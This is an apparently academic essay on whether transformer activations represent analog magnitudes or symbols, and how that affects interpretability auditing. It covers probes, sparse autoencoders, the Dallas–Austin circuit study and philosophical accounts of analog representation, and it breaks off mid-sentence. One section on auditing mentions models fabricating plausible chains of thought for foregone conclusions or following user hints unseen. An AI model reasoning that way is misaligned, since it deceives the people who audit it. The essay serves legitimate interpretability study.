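# Analog and symbolic computation in transformers, and what it means for auditing them

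## How a transformer computes, and what an auditor has to check

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Most are transformers, which compute long lists of numbers, layer after layer, to get from the text to the next word. Researchers disagree about how those numbers represent things. One account treats them as symbols, discrete items that combine by structure as words do in a sentence. Another treats them as magnitudes, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer, which rises with the temperature. The dispute is older than language models. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave it much of its present form in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), where they argued that neural networks lacked the combinatorial structure that thought requires.

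The distinction between analog and symbolic computation now has practical consequences for auditors, meaning anyone inside or outside the developer who must judge from evidence how a model reaches its outputs. An auditor can examine the text the model writes and the numbers it computes. What the auditor can prove from the numbers depends partly on what kind of representation they are.

### One prompt, start to finish

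Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", which seems to take two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The prompt is short enough to follow all the way through.

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's row in a large table. The row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. At this point, "Dallas" has the same vector in every text. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the one it received. The running total at each token position is called the residual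 stream, and an activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token.

Attention moves information between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At position i, a head multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of trained weights to get a vector called the query, qᵢ. With two further matrices it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for position i and for every earlier position j. It then compares the query with each key:

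weight of position j = softmax( qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ )

Here dₖ is the number of entries in the key vector, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head takes the weighted sum of the values and adds the result to the stream at position i. In the Dallas prompt, the model computes its answer at the last token, "is", whose starting vector carries no information about any city. Any information about Dallas that the model uses there has to arrive through attention.

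The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes every resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe this as a kind of memory lookup. Each column of the first matrix detects a pattern in the stream, and the strength of the match determines how much of the corresponding row of the second matrix the block adds to the stream. Such a lookup is one way a stream that carries "Dallas" could come to carry "Texas" too.

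After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program samples one token. Because every block only adds to the stream, each score is a sum of contributions from the heads, the feed-forward blocks and the starting vector, although a rescaling step complicates the sum. Researchers can therefore measure how much each component directly contributed to the score for "Austin".

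The program then appends the new token to the text and runs the whole computation again. This loop lets a model write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before its answer. Any intermediate result the model writes down becomes part of the input for every later token. A single pass does not write out its intermediate results. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the Dallas prompt without writing the word "Texas", so if there was a Texas step, it took place in the activations.

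### Features, and the tools for finding them

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, describe activations in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as being a question or being about dogs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define it as a function that assigns a number to each text, so a feature exists whether or not any model registers it. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store features as directions in activation space, the space with one axis for each number in the activation. In symbols:

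activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where aᵢ is the direction for feature i and zᵢ is the degree to which the text has that feature. An early piece of evidence came from word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman".

Researchers have not settled how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, several language models place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is so loose that Lee and colleagues doubt it deserves to be called a hypothesis, and they ask researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for any such claim. The formula also does not settle the dispute over symbols and magnitudes, because it allows zᵢ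 either to take just two values or to vary continuously.

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, and a model that handles ordinary text needs far more features than that. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, which means that a text with one feature also registers faintly on others. Superposition works when few features are active at once. If at most k features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, and any two directions overlap by less than ε/k, then the total interference on any feature stays below ε.

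Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read each one back with a weighted sum, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also show that reading features this way takes more dimensions than non-linear decoding. With non-linear decoding, k log(m/k) dimensions suffice up to a constant, and that figure grows only in proportion to k. A layer can therefore hold features in perfectly linear form while no set of weighted sums recovers them all. If an auditor fails to read a feature out with a linear tool, that does not show that the model lacks it.

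The usual linear tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a chosen variable from activations. A probe can do poorly even when the activations contain the relevant information, if the researchers define the variable differently from how the model represents it. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 study of a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead probed for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers.

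Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without first choosing a variable to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations through a very wide hidden layer, with a penalty that keeps most hidden units at or near zero for any given input. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that if the model uses only a few features at a time, this penalty should lead each hidden unit to represent one of them. Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a unit that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in several languages and in images. Researchers still debate whether such units are the model's own features or partly products of the method.

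Neither tool shows that the model uses the information the tool finds. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives an example from grammar. A probe may show that an activation encodes whether the subject of a sentence is plural, but the model might not use that information to choose the verb. To find out, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they edit the activations and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. When they erase the information about number, verbs agree with their subjects less reliably. In another intervention, Anthropic's researchers amplified the bridge feature, and the model answered a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself".

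Lindsey and colleagues combined these methods on the Dallas prompt. They trained a replacement model, which has 30 million features and serves as a more readable stand-in for the original, and traced which features influenced which. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these together with "capital" features promoted "Austin". They then tested this explanation on the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

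That is good evidence for a Texas step, but weaker evidence about what kind of state it is. We would expect to be able to swap one symbol for another and see the right change downstream. But the researchers also had to choose how strongly to inject the new features, and replacements that were not US states had to be injected more strongly before the answer changed.

### Why the hardware does not settle the matter

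Language models run on digital chips, which store every number in an activation as a string of bits, but this doesn't show that their computation is symbolic. The same chip can run a simulated slide rule or a theorem prover. A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths, with each number marked at a distance proportional to its logarithm. A program that simulates one stores these distances as variables, which are larger for larger numbers, and adds them. A theorem prover stores formulas and rewrites them according to rules of inference, and the proof doesn't depend on which formula's code is the larger number. Someone who saw only bits changing on the chip would have trouble telling which program was running.

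Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, says that an analog computer represents a number's quantity, while a digital computer represents its digits. If nine volts stand for nine and ten volts for ten, the voltage rises with the number. In binary, each digit has its own voltage, so going from nine (1001) to ten (1010) raises one voltage, lowers another and leaves two unchanged. But if five volts stand for 1 and zero volts for 0, each digit by itself is analog by Maley's definition, because the larger voltage represents the larger value. Whether the representation counts as analog or digital therefore depends on whether one considers a single digit or the whole number.

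Whether a representation is analog or symbolic also depends on how its states map to what they represent. *The Structure of Analog Representation* (Lee, Myers and Rabin, 2022) gives the example of a spy who taps a message in Morse code on a desk and a geologist who taps out the pattern of an earthquake. The two series of taps could be physically identical, even though the spy's represent symbolically and the geologist's analogically.

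*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard framework from cognitive science to language models. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the parts that carry out those steps. Symbols and magnitudes belong to the algorithmic level, but Ku and colleagues place sparse autoencoders and edits to activations at the implementation level. Any claim about symbols based on such experiments is therefore an inference from the implementation level to the algorithmic level, and much of the disagreement in the field is about that inference.

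Numbers that look continuous don't rule out symbols either. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) discusses what it calls the "virtual machine" defence: a system with messy, graded dynamics could be organised so that its states, described at a higher level, correspond to the discrete states of a symbol processor. McCoy (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, reports evidence of something like this in trained language models. A transformer might then implement symbols in graded vectors, which digital chips implement in bits. Only looking inside trained models can show whether they actually work this way.

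### The auditor's two tasks

An auditor may have to check whether a proposed procedure, either the model's own chain of thought or a researcher's hypothesis, produced the answer. Anthropic asks whether Claude's step-by-step explanations give the real steps or whether the model is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". A proposed procedure gives the auditor something definite to test. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" by way of "Texas" implies that replacing Texas with another state should change the capital, and Lindsey and colleagues could test that.

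An auditor may also have to detect computation that nobody has described. In the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both the two-step route and a shortcut that reached the answer without the intermediate step of Texas. An auditor who tested only the Texas step would have correctly confirmed it but missed the shortcut. That oversight is harmless here, but it would be serious if a model had settled on its answer because a user hinted at it, and then also produced a sound derivation.

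Detection is harder because the auditor has no hypothesis from which to make predictions, and because finding nothing means little unless the search was thorough. Lindsey and colleagues report that their methods can sometimes reveal worrying reasoning that isn't clear from the model's responses. They also say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The form of a model's internal states could affect both how an auditor checks a claimed procedure and how they search for undescribed computation. If the states are symbol-like, the auditor might be able to list them and check each transition against a rule. If they are magnitude-like, the match between the claimed procedure and the real one is a matter of degree, and the auditor has to decide how close it must be. A tool built to pick out separate items may also miss undescribed computation that works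 through small shifts in a quantity, and such shifts may be enough to change the model's answer.

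## What makes a representation analog

A representation is analog if its states follow the order of the things they stand for, and symbolic if the link between each state and its content is arbitrary. This distinction is separate from the one between continuous and discrete, which depends only on whether the states themselves shade into one another or come in steps. An analog representation can therefore be discrete. For example, the second hand on many clocks ticks once a second and has only sixty positions, but a clock with hands is a textbook case of analog representation.

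The ticking second hand is discrete and analog, since a larger angle still means more of the minute has gone by. A digital display is discrete and symbolic because, as Maley notes in *Structural and Analog Representation*, the digits "74" are just a different sequence from "73". A representation can also be continuous and symbolic. Lee, Myers and Rabin imagine a map with infinitely many shades of red, each standing for an arbitrarily chosen population density. The shades vary smoothly, but a slightly darker red might stand for a much emptier region.

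Researchers cannot tell whether an activation is analog or symbolic just from whether it varies smoothly or in steps.

### Density and its counterexamples

Much of the modern debate goes back to Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968), which defines analog systems as dense ones. A system is dense if there could always be a third mark between any two marks, and a third content between any two contents. The book contrasts dense systems with differentiated, or digital, ones, in which one can in principle tell which character any mark belongs to and what it stands for. Many systems are neither analog nor digital.

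Anders Weinstein (1986), in a newsgroup post titled *Re: The Analog/Digital Distinction*, explained the distinction with straight lines on paper. If any difference in length makes a different character, no measurement can settle which character a line belongs to. If lines of one to two inches form one character and lines of three to four inches another, measurement can settle it because there is a gap between the two ranges. Weinstein also quoted Goodman on watches. A minute hand is digital if people use it only to pick out one of sixty divisions, but not if they read its exact distance past the last mark. A hand that can only tick is digital by this standard.

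Density also depends on how the items are ordered. Written fractions such as 1/2 and 2/3 are easy to tell apart, so they are differentiated. They are also dense when ordered by value, because there is always another fraction between any two. In the 1976 second edition, Goodman added that an item between two others must be harder to tell from either one than those two are from each other.

David Lewis's *Analog and Digital* (1971) objects that Goodman's definition makes some devices digital that engineers call analog. Electrical analog computers sometimes took in numbers as settings of variable resistors, so that 137 ohms stood for 137. Such a resistor could be a wire with a sliding contact, or a switch that brings a whole number of 1-ohm resistors into the circuit. The computer is analog with either one, but Goodman's definition makes the switch's settings digital because there are gaps between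 them.

Lewis also described a machine that multiplies x by y with fluid. Container X holds x grams, container Y holds y grams, and container Z is empty. X drains at one gram per second, so it takes x seconds to empty. Meanwhile, a valve lets fluid run from a reservoir into Z at y grams per second. When X is empty, Z holds x × y grams. The fluid could be a liquid, whose amount varies almost continuously, or 1-gram metal pellets, whose amount changes in steps. Lewis considered both versions analog.

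In both, a physical magnitude stands for a number. Lewis noticed that this cannot be the whole definition, because digital computers fit it too. Suppose that 36 voltages spell out a number in binary. The number is

V = u₀ + 2u₁ + 4u₂ + … + 2³⁵u₃₅

where uᵢ is 1 if voltage i is positive and 0 if it is negative. V follows from the voltages by ordinary arithmetic, so it is a physical magnitude as well. Lewis therefore restricted analog representation to magnitudes that are "primitive or almost primitive", meaning that a good formulation of physics would either take them as basic or define them very simply. Resistance qualifies, as does resistance rounded to the nearest ohm, but V does not. Digital representation, in Lewis's account, relies on the many combinations of several magnitudes that each take only a few values.

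Lewis conceded that the idea of a primitive magnitude was imprecise. It is also hard to apply to a neural network, since we can't use physics to identify which of the network's quantities are basic.

John Haugeland's *Analog and Analog* (1981) approached the distinction through devices, which need not represent anything. A dimmer switch is analog even if its position does not represent the lamp's brightness. Haugeland focused on how well someone can read and copy a device's states. Someone can copy a line of text perfectly but can only approximate the position of a dimmer, where every small variation makes a difference. Haugeland also objected to Goodman by asking what would lie "between" a photograph of Carter and one of Reagan. But the ticking hand is a problem for Haugeland too, because anyone can read its position and reproduce it exactly, which seems to make it digital.

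### Maley's three conditions

Lewis asked what kind of magnitude does the representing. Maley, building on Lewis, asks how the magnitude varies with what it represents. Beck, in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, calls this the mirroring conception of the analog. Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* (2026), gives it three conditions. If R represents a quantity Q, then R is an analog representation of Q with resolution r if:

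1. R has a property P, and how much of P there is specifies how much of Q there is.
2. A monotonic function f takes each amount of Q to an amount of P, and f is a homomorphism.
3. Any rise or fall in P reflects a rise or fall in Q, but a rise or fall in Q shows up in P only if it is larger than r.

A monotonic function never reverses direction. It may run downwards, as when the sand in the top of an hourglass shrinks while the elapsed time grows. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves structure, which here means order. For a function that runs upwards:

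if a ≤ b, then f(a) ≤ f(b)

Maley's example is a thermometer whose column rises from 0 to 100 cm, in steps of 1 cm, as the temperature rises from 0 to 100 °C. Q is the temperature, P is the height and r is 1 °C. Suppose the thermometer rounds down. The column then stands at 23 cm at both 23.0 °C and 23.4 °C, and at 24 cm at 24.1 °C. A rise in the column always means the temperature has risen, but the temperature can rise a little without moving the column.

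The conditions need careful wording. A rise of at least r always moves the thermometer's column, but a smaller rise may or may not. For example, a rise from 23.9 to 24.1 °C is smaller than r but moves the column because it crosses a step. Maley's 2026 paper also states the order condition at one point with "<" instead of "≤". The stepped thermometer would violate that version, because 23.0 and 23.4 °C give the same column height. *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts* (Maley, 2023) uses "≤".

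Some philosophers require an isomorphism, which is a homomorphism that pairs items one to one. The stepped thermometer has 101 heights for infinitely many temperatures, so no such pairing is possible. One could reply that each height stands for one of exactly 101 ranges of temperature. Maley allows this but insists that resolution is a property of the representation, not of the thing represented. A clock that ticks every second and a stopwatch that counts milliseconds both measure the same thing, time, although the clock has 60 positions per minute and the stopwatch has 60,000.

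Homomorphisms are easy to construct. Suppose that 0 °C corresponds to 12 cm, 1 °C to 44 cm and 2 °C to 5 cm. This mapping preserves order if we invent an ordering of heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5. Maley excludes such cases by counting only the order that magnitudes already have, from shorter to taller and from cooler to warmer. Meeting this requirement still does not make something a representation. The temperature of the Nikola Tesla statue in Maley's office probably follows the air temperature, but the statue does not represent it. We can use Maley's conditions to decide whether a representation is analog, but we need other grounds for thinking that it is a representation.

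### The rule that links vehicles to contents

In Lee and colleagues' view, a system is instead analog or symbolic because of the rule behind its interpretation function. This function maps the system's vehicles, which do the representing, to its contents, which are what the vehicles represent. Frigerio, Giordani and Mari (2013) had already argued in *On representing information* that whether a code is analog or digital depends on how one defines the code.

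Lee and colleagues begin with two maps, each of which uses 100 shades of red for 100 population densities. In the Stipulated Population Map, a list assigns the shades to densities one by one. In the Structural Population Map, a single rule says that darker shades mean denser populations. The same shades stand for the same densities in both, so the printed maps could be identical. Lee and colleagues still class the stipulated map as symbolic and the structural one as analog. They compare this to two ways of writing a mathematical function:

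f(x) = x²

g(x) = √( (x² + 3)(x² − 2) + (6 − x²) )

The expression under the root simplifies to x⁴, so g always gives the same result as f but computes it in a different way. Mathematicians usually treat f and g as one function, but Lee and colleagues think a theory of representation should treat them as two.

Lee and colleagues explain their view with three thermometers. In the Mercury Thermometer, taller columns mean warmer temperatures. The Scrambled Thermometer pairs the same 100 heights with the same 100 temperatures in no particular order. Both thermometers have the same heights and temperatures, so if an isomorphism exists between heights and temperatures for one, it exists for the other, and its existence can't be what makes a system analog. Requiring the interpretation function itself to preserve order excludes the Scrambled Thermometer, but not the Lucky Scrambled Thermometer, in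 which someone assigns temperatures to heights at random and happens to match the Mercury Thermometer at every height. Lee and colleagues hold that the lucky one is still symbolic, because its rule is a list and doesn't use the order of heights.

One objection is that a rule can preserve an invented relation. Lee and colleagues consider a thermometer whose readings look random but whose rule preserves a relation they call "schwarmer-than", on which 92 °C is schwarmer than 70 °C and 70 °C is schwarmer than 80 °C. They offer two replies without choosing between them. We could count only natural relations, much as Maley does, or we could accept that the thermometer is analog and say that we hesitate to call it analog because people do not think in such relations.

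On John Kulvicki's rival account (2015), a representation is analog, whatever its rule, if one can group its vehicles more coarsely and get a sensible coarser grouping of its contents. For example, if mercury heights between 5 and 6 cm correspond to temperatures between 25 and 30 °C, someone can read the thermometer roughly or finely. The Stipulated Population Map is analog on this account because neighbouring shades stand for neighbouring densities. Lee and colleagues reply that this kind of grouping is a symptom of analog representation, and that order-preserving rules explain why it works.

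Kulvicki's test is much easier to apply to a trained network, for which nobody wrote down a rule. Recording which activation goes with which quantity gives a researcher a list of pairs, and the Mercury Thermometer and the Lucky Scrambled Thermometer look the same on such a list. To find anything like a rule, the researcher has to examine how the rest of the network uses the activation.

### Measuring how analog a system is

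Lee and colleagues also think that being analog is a matter of degree, and they define three measures of it. Mirroring is the share of the system that preserves order:

mirroring = size of the largest order-preserving part ÷ size of the whole system

Suppose a map has 100 shades, and darker shades mean denser populations, except that the two darkest are swapped. Removing one of those two shades and its density restores the order, so mirroring is 0.99. If the rule uses no relations, mirroring is zero.

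Purity measures how much of the difference between vehicles comes from relations that the rule uses. Lee and colleagues imagine ten letters that stand for ten cities. Each letter comes in three sizes, and a larger letter means a larger population. A big A and a big B are each larger than the same set of letters, so they have the same structural profile, although they stand for different cities. The system has three structural profiles, one for each size, and ten nominal profiles, one for each letter, which account for the differences that size leaves out.

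purity = structural profiles ÷ (structural profiles + nominal profiles)

That gives 3/13 for the city letters. If every vehicle in a system has its own structural profile, the system has no nominal profiles and its purity is 1.

Mass is simply the number of structural profiles. It separates a heat map with 10 colours from one with 1,000, which have the same mirroring and purity. The definitions give these scores:

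| System | Mirroring | Purity | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Thermometer, 100 heights | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Lucky Scrambled Thermometer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Population map with the two darkest shades swapped | 0.99 | 1 | 99 |
| City letters in three sizes | 1 | 3/13 | 3 |
| Heat map with 10 colours | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Heat map with 1,000 colours | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Thermometer whose colour also shows cloud cover | 1 | 100/103 | 100 |

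The last system is a hybrid. Its column has 100 possible heights for temperature and three colours for clear, partly cloudy and overcast skies. The column is perfectly analog if we ignore its colour and perfectly symbolic if we ignore its height. A single vehicle can therefore be analog in one respect and symbolic in another, and the same could be true of a single activation.

Lee and colleagues use their theory to explain why a system might be analog or symbolic. An analog system is easy to learn because one rule covers any number of contents, while a symbolic system is easier to modify. Someone with a list that pairs inkblots with fruits can change the entry for one inkblot without changing the rest, but on a map where darker means denser, it is hard to change what one shade means without also changing what the others mean. Symbols can also stand for things that have no useful order.

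### Structure that a computation uses

Neuroscientists and philosophers often call a representation structural when relations among its parts match relations among the things it represents. The standard example is a map, where the distances between marks match the distances between places. The philosopher Nicholas Shea counts maps, but not thermometers, as structural representations. In the 2026 paper, Maley argues that analog and structural representation are the same thing, and that maps and thermometers differ only in their dimensions.

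In a greyscale photograph, the grey level at each point follows the amount of light in the scene, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature. The mercury varies over time, while the grey level varies across the picture. The positions in the picture also preserve order, since a point further left in the photograph represents a point further left in the scene. If we place thermometers all over a region and plot their readings, we get a heat map, and Maley sees no point between the single thermometer and the map at which one kind of representation turns into another.

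Following work by Shea and others, Fintan Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a system can have analog structure without using that structure to represent anything. The structure can still be useful, because if similar vehicles (the internal states that carry content) have similar contents, a little noise in a vehicle causes only a small error. But unless some computation uses the relation between two vehicles, that relation does not represent a relation between the things they stand for.

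Mallory's example is attention, where the dot product of a query and a key depends on how the two vectors lie relative to each other. This makes information in the relations between activations available to the rest of the model. Mallory contrasts attention with recurrent networks, an older design that compresses a text into one running vector and has no operation for computing such relations. Mallory thinks adding dimensions does not help if no operation is sensitive to them. Mallory also thinks language models contain several representational formats at once.

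The original paper defined both analog and structural representation by partial isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing that may leave some items out. Mallory now agrees with Maley that homomorphism is better, but for a different reason. Mallory's function runs from vehicles to contents and lets several vehicles in a system have the same content, which a one-to-one pairing would forbid. Maley's function runs from quantities to vehicles and lets many temperatures share one height. A language model might well need both functions if it groups close values together and also encodes the same value differently in different contexts.

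The rest of the disagreement is partly about words. Maley wants to separate representations from the computations that operate on them, with good reason, since a photograph represents a scene even if nobody is processing it. But Maley also accepts that a match in structure may go unused. Neurons in the brain's primary visual cortex form a map of the visual field, and the philosopher Marc Artiga has suggested that this layout could be a side effect of how the brain saves energy as it develops, with no role in later processing. Maley says that for both brains and large language models, we need independent evidence that something is a representation at all, including evidence of its effects downstream. An auditor would therefore have to collect much the same evidence under either view, although Mallory would require evidence of use before calling a representation structural, while Maley would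 require it before calling anything in a network a representation.

### From thermometers to trained networks

Suppose a researcher thinks a language model uses an analog state to represent the temperature in a weather report. To make the claim testable, the researcher has to specify a magnitude, an ordering, a resolution and a use.

The magnitude has to be a quantity computable from the activations, such as how far the residual stream extends in a certain direction. Recovering the temperature with a linear probe is not enough to show that the representation is analog, because a probe computes a weighted sum, and so does Lewis's formula for V. If the model stored the temperature in binary across several entries of the vector, a probe with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would read it perfectly, even though the representation is digital.

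This magnitude has to be ordered in the same way as the quantity it is supposed to represent, and both should have that order independently of the researcher's analysis. The researcher also has to say what the quantity is, because the state might follow the temperature outdoors or only a pattern in how people write about warm and cold weather. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models*, examines what it would take for a structural match to give these models content about anything beyond text.

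Resolution matters because a coarse analog state can look like a symbol. Maley imagines two detectors that stop a supermarket conveyor belt when an item reaches the end. One registers whether the item has broken a beam of light. The other measures the distance to the item and switches when that distance falls below a threshold. Both have two outputs, but engineers could give the distance detector ten outputs for ten distances, whereas the beam is either broken or not. Maley therefore counts the distance detector as an analog representation at its lowest resolution, and does not count the beam detector as analog. A feature in a language model that seems to be either on or off could be of either kind, and a researcher who tests only two temperatures could not tell which.

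Finally, something in the model has to use the magnitude as a magnitude. Katz (2015), in *Analog representations and their users*, argues that only a representational scheme together with its user can be analog or digital. Inside a network, the users are the later layers. A researcher could test how they use the magnitude with a causal intervention that sets it between the values the model normally produces for 10 °C and 20 °C. If the later layers rely on the order of these values, the model should behave as though the reported temperature were around 15 °C. If the model behaves as though the temperature were 10 °C for magnitudes up to some point and 20 °C for magnitudes beyond it, the later layers may be treating the two values as separate entries in a list.

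## What makes a representation symbolic, and the debate over systematicity

A symbol system is a set of discrete items that stand for things by convention, with rules for combining them into expressions and for operating on those expressions according to their form. In written arithmetic, for example, the shape of "7" has nothing to do with the number seven. The expressions "4 − 7" and "7 − 4" contain the same items, but the rules of subtraction give different results because the items are in different positions.

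An arbitrary link to content is only one part of what makes a representation symbolic. In Lee, Myers and Rabin's Stipulated Population Map, a list pairs shades of red with population densities. The map has 100 symbols but no way to combine two of them into an expression with a new meaning.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thinking requires a symbol system. Neural networks, then called connectionist models, would therefore either fail to explain thought or turn out to be symbol systems built from unusual parts. In response, connectionists worked out how a vector could hold a symbolic structure.

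### The parts of a symbol system

*Connectionism and cognitive architecture* defines "Classical" models of the mind as those in which mental representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics, and mental processes are sensitive to the structure of those representations. Combinatorial syntax means that some representations are atomic and others have parts. Combinatorial semantics means that the content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its parts and how they are arranged. A process is sensitive to structure if it applies to representations because of their form. For example, a process that turns anything of the form P&Q into P derives A from A&B, and (A or B or C) from (A or B or C) & (D or E or F).

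Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that both infer A from A&B. The first writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. The second is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The expression "A&B" on the tape contains "A" as a part, but the node has no meaningful parts, and its label is only there for human readers. Relabelling the nodes would not affect how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the first machine does.

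The two claims also apply to the physical machine. If F maps expressions to physical states, then a Classical system needs some physical relation B such that

F(P&Q) = B( F(P), F(Q) )

and the system has to use the same B every time it joins two expressions with "&". The states for P and Q don't have to lie side by side, but they and their arrangement must be what causes the system's behaviour.

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, give a longer list of what symbol systems can do. A structure has roles, such as subject and object, and each role has a filler. The system can move, copy or compare a filler as a whole, and the filler remains the same item wherever it goes. Fillers can have parts of their own, including parts of the same type as the whole. Their example turns "the program was translated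 by a compiler" into "translated(a compiler, the program)", by the template

x was V by y → V(y, x)

Here x stands for the whole phrase "the program", and the template would work just as well on nonsense words.

### The argument from systematicity

A tourist could memorise from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that native speakers are never like this. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity, and they argue from it as follows:

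1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that a stands in some relation to b can also think that b stands in that relation to a.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same constituents in different positions.
3. Connectionist networks have no such constituents, unless they implement a symbol system.

This leaves connectionists with a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* states in terms of the language of thought, Fodor's name for a symbol system in which thinking takes place. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind, but if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to one. Fodor and Pylyshyn did allow that networks might have a smaller role, carrying out the mental processes that consist of statistical inference, and they described networks as "analog machines" for that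 purpose.

Fodor and Pylyshyn deliberately kept the first premise modest by relying on systematicity, which doesn't require assuming that people's abilities are unlimited. An older argument relied on productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of new sentences. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, objected that people can barely understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that limited memory could explain this, since people easily follow a long sentence about a dog that chased a cat that ate a rat, and so on back to "the house that Jack built". They also extended the claim of systematicity to animals. They expected that an animal that can learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger. They conceded that this was an empirical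 question but said they were "prepared to bet" on the answer.

People may be less systematic than the premise implies. O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues argue in *How Limited Systematicity Emerges* that human cognition is systematic only to a limited extent. They describe full systematicity as the ability to process the form of something whatever its contents, so that anyone who can process one noun-verb-object sentence can process any other. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves set idioms aside, because understanding "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help much with "kicked the bucket". Limited systematicity would still need an explanation, but the explanation wouldn't have to be a system of exact rules.

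The second premise is plausible because constituents make systematicity easy to explain. An English sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, in that order. "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, so either can come first. If sentences had no parts, understanding one of these two sentences would help with the other no more than understanding "rabbit" helps with "tree". The explanation also requires words to mean roughly the same thing wherever they occur. For example, "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

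However, constituents do not guarantee systematicity. Someone could write a grammar in which "John" can be a subject but never an object. A machine that used it would have complex expressions and structure-sensitive rules but could not represent that the girl loves John. To explain systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn have to assume both that thoughts have constituents and that the mind's grammar allows the same constituents as subject and object. A connectionist could make a similar assumption about how a network learns.

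The third premise drew the most replies. Many connectionists used distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units stands for one item. Such a pattern has parts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that these parts are constituents. If a network represents a cup by a set of features that includes having a handle, "has a handle" is part of the definition of a cup, but not part of the representation in the way that the word "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

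Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, replied that the argument applied only to networks with one unit for each item. Smolensky illustrated this with Pylyshyn's suggestion of subtracting the pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee". The result represents coffee in a cup, with features that might include brown liquid with a flat top surface, hot liquid, burnt odour, and brown liquid touching porcelain. Replacing the cup with a can, a tree or a man would give a different pattern each time. Smolensky concluded that networks do have constituents, but only approximate ones whose internal patterns change with context. In a symbolic expression, by contrast, a symbol's context consists of the other symbols around it.

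Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this too vague to explain inference. If "slower than" only has similar meanings in the two premises about turtles and rabbits, we still need to know what kind of similarity makes the conclusion follow. The coffee example also shows how a pattern could contain coffee and a cup, but not how it could record which of two nouns is the subject.

### The binding problem

Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem: how does a network represent which elements go with which positions? One early proposal was to give each combination its own feature, so that "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that this fails for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". The set for that sentence is

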